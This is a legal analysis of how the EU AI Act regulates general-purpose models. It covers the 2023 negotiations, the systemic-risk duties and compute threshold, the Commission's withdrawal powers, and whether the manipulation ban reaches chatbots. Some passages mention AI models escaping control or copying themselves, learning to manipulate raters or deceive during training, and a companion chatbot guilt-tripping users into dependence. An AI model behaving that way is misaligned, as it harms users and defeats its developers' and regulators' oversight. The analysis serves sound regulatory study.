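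In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argued that self-regulation would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to thousands of smaller companies and public agencies that use their models. If a model had a security flaw or a discriminatory bias, those users would spread it to many products. He also asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions.

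His objection about costs is strong, and the supporters of Article 28b had made a similar argument. But he overstated his case when he wrote that the non-paper allowed no external check, because it did let a governance body check model cards. His evidence on lobbying is also weaker. He cites €97 million a year in spending by technology companies, but that figure comes from a report published in 2021 and covers all their lobbying of the EU institutions, so it does little to explain why three governments changed course in November 2023.

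### The Commission's compromise

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. According to Taylor Wessing, it kept two tiers but weakened the duties in them. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and distinguished these models from general-purpose AI systems, as the three governments had requested. Providers of all general-purpose AI models would publish model cards. Providers would have additional duties for models with systemic risk, which the Commission initially wanted to identify by computing power. The Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice to help companies comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

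Members of the Parliament discussed the proposal with the Council and the Commission on 21 November. They did not agree on it, but it became the new basis for negotiation. Spain then consulted the other governments, rewrote the proposal, and sent them the new version on 28 November.

In this second note, the Council of the European Union acknowledged that the text contained "only very limited obligations". Providers of all general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document their models, inform the companies that built on them, respect copyright law, summarise their training data, and make AI-generated content detectable. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect their models against cyberattacks, and help the Commission draw up codes of practice.

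A model would enter the upper tier if it had "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matched or exceeded the most advanced models, or if it had a large effect on the EU market. It would be presumed to meet the first criterion if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The AI Office could also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers whose model met the criteria could object that it did not pose systemic risks.

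Spain's note had two features that matter for the question of a ban. First, the Commission would be able to fine providers only about a year after it had adopted the necessary detailed rules, to give companies time to adapt. Spain had not yet filled in the maximum percentage for the fines.

The second was a power to take a model off the market. If the Commission's evaluation of a model raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", it could require the provider to reduce the risk, including by restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission could first hold talks with the provider, and could end the matter by making the provider's own commitments binding.

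This power would have let the Commission force the pathogen model off the market if the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Unlike a conditional prohibition, it would not have stopped the developer from releasing the model first. The Commission would have had to notice the danger, evaluate the model and decide to act.

Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported on 30 November that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach. Ambassadors discussed the text the next day.

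### The text of 6 December

The final trilogue started with a further revision, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. It was stricter than Spain's note of 28 November in several respects:

- It lowered the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so it would have exceeded the new threshold but not the old one.
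- It required providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to report the model's energy consumption.
- It extended their duty to assess and reduce risks to those that may arise from developing a model, even before release.
- It let the Commission impose detailed rules if nobody had finished an adequate code of practice in time.

Other changes favoured developers. Only providers of models with systemic risk would have to evaluate them under standard protocols. The number of business users would no longer trigger the stricter duties automatically, but would be one of several factors for the AI Office to consider. Models with openly published weights would be exempt from most of the duties unless they posed systemic risks. This exemption was valuable to Mistral, which had released its first model openly in September, but many researchers and smaller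 companies wanted it too.

A proposed recital listed the dangers that international discussions had identified. They included easier development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains a law but does not impose duties. Still, the negotiators were now explicitly discussing dangerous capabilities, which hardly anyone had done when the Commission proposed the Act. They responded with duties to assess and reduce the risks.

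### Three days in December

The trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators reached provisional terms on general-purpose models by early Thursday, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They stopped at 1pm that day, after 22 hours, and resumed on Friday morning. They announced a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, after about 37 hours of talks.

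Agence Europe judged that the Parliament had prevailed on models. The deal included binding duties, two tiers and the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It kept codes of practice as a way for providers to comply with the law, whereas the three governments had wanted codes of conduct in place of the law. Companies that broke their obligations under the Act could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

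The second session, on Friday, was about the list of prohibited practices, the police and national security. The governments did better in this session. In a note of 24 November, the Council of the European Union had already told member states which of the Parliament's new bans Spain was prepared to accept: the ban on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV, a ban on inferring emotions that applied only at work and in education, and narrow versions of the bans on biometric categorisation and predictive policing. Spain proposed to classify much of the rest as high-risk, including identifying people in recorded footage.

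The Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition. Police could use it to prevent terrorist attacks, find victims, or find people suspected of certain listed crimes. They would need prior authorisation and an assessment of the risks to fundamental rights. Governments also secured an exemption for military and defence uses, and an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk system before it passes its conformity assessment. In return, the Parliament obtained more safeguards, including a duty for some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Spain had told the other governments that a deal would be impossible without some version of this duty, and had linked it to the negotiations on prohibitions and police powers.

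The governments had been defending police exceptions since 2022, long before anyone proposed binding duties for foundation models, and would probably have fought for them whatever happened on models. The Parliament's concessions on facial recognition may therefore not have been a simple exchange for its gains on models, although the timing fits and the negotiators were working towards a single agreement.

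### Five texts compared

| Text | Who is covered | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Sanctions | Any prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28b, June 2023 | Providers of all foundation models | Releasing a foundation model | Reduce foreseeable risks, manage data, reach appropriate levels of performance and safety, document and register the model | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | None on capabilities, but no release before the provider meets the requirements |
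| October tiers | Providers of foundation models and of widely used general-purpose systems | Computing power or number of users for the upper tiers | Documentation, evaluation and internal red-teaming; outside red-teaming for very capable models | Not yet drafted | None reported |
| Non-paper, 18 November | Developers of foundation models | Developing a foundation model | Model card and code of conduct | None at first; possible after repeated breaches | None |
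| Text of 6 December | Providers of general-purpose models, with some open-source exemptions | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or an AI Office decision, for the upper tier | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; for the upper tier also evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Left to a separate chapter | None |
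| Deal of 8 December | As on 6 December | As on 6 December | Largely as on 6 December | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None on model capabilities; a longer list of banned uses |

### Did the three governments prevent a ban?

None of the five texts would have prohibited a model because of what it could do, so France, Germany and Italy had no such ban to remove when they publicly fought the rules for models. Their resistance therefore does not explain why the Act bans no dangerous capability. At most, it can explain why the duties for developers are fairly light.

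Resistance from France, Germany and Italy only partly explains the compromise. The Parliament gave up uniform duties for all foundation models in October, before the talks broke down. The three governments then failed to get their main demands, because the final text includes the binding duties and two-tier system they had opposed. Its maximum fine is also higher than the one in the Parliament's June text.

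The resistance probably had more influence on how the duties work. Codes of practice became central to compliance, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. This delay resembles the period without sanctions requested in the non-paper. Only ten days after the non-paper appeared, Spain proposed a delay of about a year.

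The loss of Article 28b is the best evidence for a larger effect. If the Parliament accepted tiers because it expected the large member states to reject that article, their opposition removed something close to a conditional prohibition, though the article set no level of danger. The power to withdraw a model would have done more against a dangerous capability. That power appeared in Spain's text after the non-paper, and a version of it is in the final Act.

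The dispute may also have used up time and attention. In November, supporters of strict rules had to defend having any binding duties at all, so the researchers backed Spain's compromise in their letter instead of asking for more. Without the non-paper, supporters of strict rules might have pushed for stronger safeguards. A new ban would still have been difficult to introduce at that stage, because neither the Parliament nor the Council had included one in its negotiating position.

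Finally, the Parliament is unlikely to have wanted a capability ban but kept quiet because it knew the governments would refuse. On facial recognition, it demanded a complete ban even though it knew the Council opposed one, and it defended that demand until the last day of the negotiations.

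## The 2024 text: duties for models with systemic risk

The December 2023 deal on general-purpose models became Chapter V of the AI Act. Some governments remained unhappy with it. The Italian lawyer Innocenzo Genna reports in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024) that they discussed returning to the trilogue before the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

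Articles 53 and 54 require providers of all general-purpose models to document their models for the AI Office and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties limits what a model can do. The duties that deal with danger apply only to models "with systemic risk".

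### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares models with each other and doesn't name any specific ability, so the best model would qualify even if it were harmless. The standard also changes as models improve, so an ability that put a model at the top in 2024 may be ordinary two years later.

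The European Parliament and Council then define a systemic risk as one that meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the models.

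The early 2024 version that Genna quotes joined reach and harm with "and". The adopted text uses "or", which widens the definition. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen could therefore pose a systemic risk even with few customers.

The first condition is hard to apply. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed weapons, cybersecurity and disinformation among the model's risks, but most of the listed risks had already appeared in smaller models. If a weaker model already gave some help with pathogens, a provider could argue that the risk was not "specific" to the most advanced ones. The European Commission reads the definition more broadly. In a set of questions and answers, it describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

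### Which models are covered

Under Article 51, a model falls into the stricter category if technical tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since few people agree on how to test for "high-impact capabilities", the Act keeps the negotiators' shortcut and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

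*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, explains why the Act uses computing power. It says that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after its release, and calls training computation "one of the relevant approximations" of those capabilities. A developer can also calculate the amount of computation in advance, unlike test results.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the necessary figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore:

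6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes another rough method, which multiplies the speed of the computers by the time they ran. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of chip time. Each chip could do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Meta achieved around 40% of that:

(3.08 × 10⁷ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

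Both results are about four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact capabilities. The results differ by about 15%, which would matter only for a model near the threshold. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the first method gives about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

These calculations may leave out the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material that another model produces), which Recital 111 includes. The recital does not include the computation a model later uses to answer questions, so a developer that improves its model's answers by letting it work on them for longer does not get closer to the threshold.

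*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 25. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself but the Parliament or the Council can block. According to recital 111, the threshold should change over time to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Raising it would keep the category small as developers spend more on training, but would also remove duties that now apply to some models.

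For models below the threshold, Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation, or the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
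- its reach in the EU, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Carey objects that the annex does not explain how to weigh these criteria or whether a model must meet all of them. The criteria also mostly measure size, ability and popularity, and only the mention of biological sequences hints at a particular danger. A model that only designed proteins would fall outside Chapter V, however dangerous, because it would not be general-purpose.

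Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept that argument. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

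### The four duties in Article 55

The provider's first duty is to evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to do adversarial testing (red-teaming). Unlike Spain's October 2023 plan, Article 55 does not require approved outside testers. Genna expects a lot to depend on how much testing the AI Office considers sufficient.

The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model. This is the most important duty and the vaguest, because Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much. Article 9, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The legal standard is therefore clearer for a tool that sorts CVs than for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. In practice,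 the Code of Practice has to supply much of what is missing.

Third, the provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Genna doubts that model providers will always have the information, because other companies usually run the systems in which incidents happen. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a provider discovers in testing that its model can design a weapon, the discovery does not meet this definition, and the provider would have to deal with it under the duty to mitigate risks.

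Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Anyone who stole the model's weights could try to remove its safeguards, so for a dangerous model, security may matter as much as any rule about release. However, the Act does not prohibit the provider from publishing the weights, even if the model poses systemic risks.

### Dangerous capabilities in the preamble

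The Act does discuss specific dangerous capabilities, but in recital 110 of its preamble. The recital covers the dangers listed in the draft of 6 December 2023, such as help with biological weapons, help with hacking, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* also mentions models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city".

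The recital states that risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists circumstances that make them worse, including autonomy, access to tools and the possibility of removing safeguards. This is a reasonable summary of what worried researchers in 2023. But the operative wording is mild, recording that international approaches have "identified the need to pay attention" to these risks.

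Articles 51 to 55 do not name any of these abilities. A recital can help a court interpret an article, so a provider would struggle to convince a judge that assistance with biological weapons was not the sort of risk the Act was meant to cover. But a recital cannot create a prohibition. If the model that helps with pathogens crossed the threshold, its developer would have to meet the duties in Article 55, but could then release it without anyone's permission.

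In Article 5, the legislators described each prohibited practice in detail. A similar ban on models that help with biological weapons would have needed a precise definition of that help and a test for it, and recital 110 contains neither.

### What the Commission can require

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can first ask a provider for documents and information. If these don't show whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

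Article 93 contains the stronger powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

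The first item oddly omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. Perhaps the drafters thought the second item covered it. Either way, the Commission can fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55.

Surprisingly, the text requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission can ask for mitigation measures, but not before it can ask for withdrawal. Read literally, this means the Commission needs more evidence to ask for better safeguards than to take the model off the market. Spain's draft of 28 November 2023 had treated withdrawal as one way of reducing a risk that an evaluation had found. The Commission would be unwise to rely on the difference, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably ask why it had withdrawn a valuable product without properly examining it.

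The Act also defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can easily recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching off access. Recall is nearly useless once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, because the provider can stop distributing them but cannot delete the copies.

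As in Spain's draft, the AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the European Commission can close the matter by making the provider's own commitments binding. The Commission will probably prefer this route in many cases, because it is quicker than a contested order and the provider knows best how to change its model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for models, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a prohibited practice under Article 5, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for keeping a dangerous model on sale against the Commission's instructions, and up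 to €1.4 billion for selling a social scoring system.

### Where the duties stop

The rules for models apply to providers anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market, according to the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. As with systems, giving the model away does not avoid the rules. Building the model into the provider's own product and offering that product also counts as "placing on the market", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). OpenAI therefore could not avoid the duties by offering Europeans only ChatGPT. But a company that sold its model only in the United States would have no duties under Chapter V.

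Research and testing before release are also outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds this exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model and in the article on scope. The exclusion is in tension with Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development, and with recital 110, which refers to the model's entire lifecycle. Most plausibly, a provider that brings a model to the EU market must also have dealt with the risks of developing it. If the model never reaches that market, the duty probably never applies, although an accident during development could be just as serious.

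The rules are less clear when a developer uses its own model internally. The preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, according to the Commission's 2024 explanation, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory in Paris that gave its staff an assistant based on an unreleased frontier model would therefore probably have to comply with Article 55. The laboratory might argue that the assistant was part of its research, and the text does not settle which rule would prevail.

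A laboratory in San Francisco that did the same would generally fall outside the duties, because it would not have supplied anything in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the duties can extend to internal processes that affect the rights of people in the Union, which might cover a few such cases. The gap matters because some of the dangers in recital 110, such as a model copying itself or escaping control, do not depend on whether the developer has started selling the model.

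The Act also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion mentions systems but not models, so a company that sold the same model to the public and to an army would keep its duties for the model, even though the army's system would be exempt. A model built only for an army would probably be outside the Act too, because the Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security.

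### Is "systemic risk" a workable legal category?

Genna calls the definition of systemic risk "somewhat tautological", and IAPP also finds it circular. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as whatever the most advanced models have, without specifying what a provider should prevent.

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, develops this criticism most thoroughly. He argues that legislators used "systemic risk" as a substitute for knowledge they lacked, and so made uncertainty a permanent part of the law. He compares this with EU fishing-net rules, which aimed to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the policy because catching the large fish could weaken the stock. He thinks a threshold based on past models may likewise measure the wrong thing in future ones.

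Carey is right that computing power is a crude measure, but he goes too far when he says that the threshold rests on the assumption that models below it pose no systemic risk. The Commission can designate such a model individually, as he explains elsewhere in the article. The presumption is better understood as a way to find most of the relevant models with little effort.

He also worries that providers will define the risks they have to reduce, and will favour those they can measure. They might test carefully whether a model helps with chemical weapons, but neglect gradual damage to democracy or fundamental rights. This is a real danger, although it is difficult to see who else could do the first assessment, since hardly anyone outside the company has access to the model before release. The AI Office can partly remedy this by doing its own evaluations, provided it has enough skilled staff.

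Carey's third complaint is that the Act regulates models and systems separately. A product that contains a dangerous model may face only transparency rules if its purpose is not on the high-risk list. For instance, a company could build an advertising tool on the model that helps with pathogens and have no duty to check for that ability. Carey concedes that giving such companies more duties could overburden small firms. The gap is narrower than he suggests, because Article 55 makes the model's provider responsible for risks from its use, including in other companies' products. The gap is wider when the second company creates the danger, for example by connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

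Genna worries instead that vague criteria let the Commission conduct industrial policy by choosing which companies face stricter rules. The threshold limits this freedom by automatically covering the largest models, but the Commission still has considerable discretion over smaller ones and over providers' requests for exemption.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* is more sympathetic, arguing that the new category adds to the Act's risk-based approach without abandoning it, because dangers from very capable models are by nature not tied to one use. It also describes a study for the Commission on online disinformation that suggests how to define systemic risk more precisely. The more harmful the content, the smaller the audience needed to make the risk systemic. By the same rule, a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk with only a handful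 of users, while a mildly biased model would need millions.

A vague category is tolerable when it triggers a duty to test and reduce risks. A provider that misjudges whether its model falls in the category may do some unnecessary work or have to correct its safeguards. The same definitions would not suit a ban on capabilities, because companies would not know in advance what was illegal. A ban on models that match the most advanced ones would also outlaw the leading model of the day, whether or not it was dangerous.

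### Does Article 93 amount to a conditional prohibition?

Article 93 lets the Commission impose something like a conditional prohibition on a single model. If the Commission evaluated the model that helps with pathogens and found its safeguards inadequate, it could require the provider to withdraw the model from the market until the safeguards improved.

But Article 93 is not itself a conditional prohibition, because it bars no model from the market until the Commission chooses to act. The Commission also has to build the case against a model, whereas a company that wants to sell a new medicine has to prove first that it is safe. And because the Act doesn't specify which safeguards must be in place or which risks are unacceptable, neither the Commission nor the provider can know beforehand when a model must be taken off the market.

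EU law allows companies to sell only safe consumer products, and authorities use recalls to enforce that rule. Chapter V gives the Commission a recall power but contains no rule that only safe models may be sold.

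## February 2025: can the ban on manipulative AI reach deceptive general-purpose models?

Chapter V of the Act lets a provider release a dangerous model, so an outright ban would have to come from Article 5. Most of the prohibitions there are too specific to help. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) is more promising because it depends partly on what a system does to people, not only on its intended purpose. If a chatbot manipulated users into hurting themselves, the ban might apply even if its maker only wanted to sell a helpful assistant.

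The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved the content of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the fullest explanation of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the ban requires

| Element | Proposal of April 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
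|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | Used "in order to" materially distort it | Has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting it |
| Decision | No separate condition | Appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |
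| Likelihood of harm | Caused or likely | Caused or reasonably likely |
| Who suffers it | The person affected or another person | The person affected, another person or a group |

Suppose a firm uses a chatbot to write to lonely pensioners about a worthless investment. Under the 2021 wording, the firm would probably have escaped the ban, because the pensioners read the messages consciously and lost only money. Under the final text, a regulator could argue that false claims about the investment are a deceptive technique, that they prevented the pensioners from making an informed decision, and that losing their savings is significant harm. The regulator would also have to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

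The ban's final wording addresses ALLAI's three main objections to the 2021 version, about subliminal techniques, intent and financial loss. The Future of Privacy Forum says legislators included harm to groups to prevent discriminatory effects. But legislators also made the ban harder to apply by requiring that the harm be "significant" and that the technique impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

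Few chatbots need subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. The other two categories, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, matter more for general-purpose AI. The European Commission understands purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. One of its examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them. The ban can apply even if people notice the attempt, as long as they cannot resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

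The Act's wording leaves unclear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive". The Commission lists deceptive techniques separately, without the adverb, which makes the ban broader. If a court disagreed, the ban would be harder to apply to deception that nobody intended.

The Commission borrows from EU consumer law to explain "material distortion". Under that law, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can mislead because of how a company presents it. Under the AI Act, authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, but they may consider the effect on one person if the system tailors its manipulation to that person. This is useful for applying the ban to chatbots, which adapt to each user.

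Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. *Recital 29* of the AI Act describes it as "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests". Under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it, and how vulnerable they are. A serious injury would count, but a bruise normally would not. Damage to society can make the harm more significant, but the main types of harm all concern people. It would therefore be difficult to apply the ban to a chatbot that changed how people voted but did not otherwise hurt them.

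The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the Article 5 bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines. That advice is hard to reconcile with some of the Commission's broad readings of the manipulation ban.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Commission considers that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the company using the system, or the system itself. It distinguishes this objective from the provider's declared "intended purpose", since a company is unlikely to mention manipulation in its instructions or advertising. Under the logic of 2021, a harmless declared purpose would have kept GPT-3 free of duties, but it does not protect a chatbot from the manipulation ban.

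The ban can also apply when nobody had such an objective. The Commission imagines a well-being chatbot meant to help people live healthily that instead pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot would be illegal if users could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer, for example, a heart attack. According to the guidelines, it is enough that the chatbot is "capable of" distorting certain users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

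Here the Commission comes close to prohibiting a capability when safeguards are missing. However, the Act's ban applies only if harm has happened or is reasonably likely, and a court would probably not accept a capability alone as proof of that. The Commission's example assumes that some users will follow the advice.

A system may also learn to manipulate people without anyone designing it to. According to the European Commission, this may happen because the training data contains many examples of manipulation, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. A model can get good ratings by manipulating the raters. Systems may also learn to deceive because deception helps them perform a task. The ban can cover all these cases because it concerns the techniques a system uses, whatever their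 origin.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to distinguish incidental manipulation from manipulation that a system has learned. In practice, a case may depend more on the precautions than on this distinction.

The Commission is similarly lenient about false output. Language models often invent facts (known as hallucination), and if every invented fact counted as deception, the ban would cover nearly every chatbot. The Commission therefore says that a system may fall outside the ban if it presents false information only incidentally, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The system should also not be meant for, or used in, sensitive areas where serious harm is likely, such as health, education or elections.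 That last condition is a problem for general-purpose chatbots, because people ask them about all three.

The guidelines apply the bans explicitly to general-purpose systems. Providers must not sell one that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. Before release, they should take measures such as:

- designing the system safely and adding technical safeguards;
- giving users information about the system and control over it;
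- forbidding prohibited uses in the terms of use;
- giving customers proper instructions, including on human oversight.

The measures should be effective and verifiable, but providers only have to use feasible and proportionate means to prevent misuse that they can reasonably foresee. Customers should not bypass the safeguards. The Commission expects less of providers when a ban depends on a very specific purpose. For example, a provider may not know that an employer is using its system to read employees' emotions, but it can test for itself whether its chatbot manipulates people.

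These precautions matter more here than in the rest of Article 5, where managing the risk well is no defence. As the Commission reads it, the manipulation ban works much like a conditional prohibition, because it does not apply to a chatbot whose safeguards make significant harm unlikely, unless the chatbot causes such harm anyway.

### How well current models persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the study and employs several of the researchers. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

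In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
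|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

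The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to human-length messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence. Talking to professionals from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

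These results show that models can change people's minds, but they show little about harm. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is not significant harm, and neither is changing one's opinion of a policy. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and a separate follow-up found no remaining effect on donations. The participants were volunteers in a paid survey and had little at stake, so the results may not carry over to decisions about savings or medical treatment.

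Most of this persuasion was probably lawful too. The European Commission exempts persuasion that gives people relevant and accurate information, is open about the system's purpose, and leaves them free to decide. A chatbot that provides good arguments may even help people make a more informed decision.

The findings on accuracy are more worrying. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner had made things up. This supports the case that a chatbot spreading falsehoods could impair people's decisions without their noticing. A regulator would still have to prove that significant harm was likely. That depends partly on what the chatbot is persuading people to do, since the same skill could raise money for a charity or help a fraudster.

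### A companion chatbot that fosters dependence

Companion chatbots act as a user's friend or partner. The European Commission suggests that the ban may cover, for example, a chatbot that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages behaviour resembling addiction, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. But the Commission considers a chatbot lawful if it is merely appealing and engaging and does not otherwise manipulate users in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

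Suppose an AI companion tells users that it will suffer if they log off, and some of them give up sleep and stop seeing friends to keep it company. The appeal to guilt is a manipulative technique that affects how people spend their time, and a serious decline in their mental health would be significant harm. It would not matter whether the company wrote these messages or the system learned to send them because they keep people online.

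The company could reply that lonely or depressed people are more likely to use such an app. This is a serious objection, because the ban does not cover harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control. The regulator would need good evidence, such as records showing that use became compulsive after the company introduced a feature. If the company had seen those records and kept the feature, its defence would be much weaker.

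The ban can therefore apply to a companion chatbot if its manipulation is likely to cause serious dependence and its provider has done too little to prevent this. The case would be easier to make if the users were children, because Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, and it does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness as such, although the Commission thinks the manipulation ban may.

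### A model that misleads its own developers

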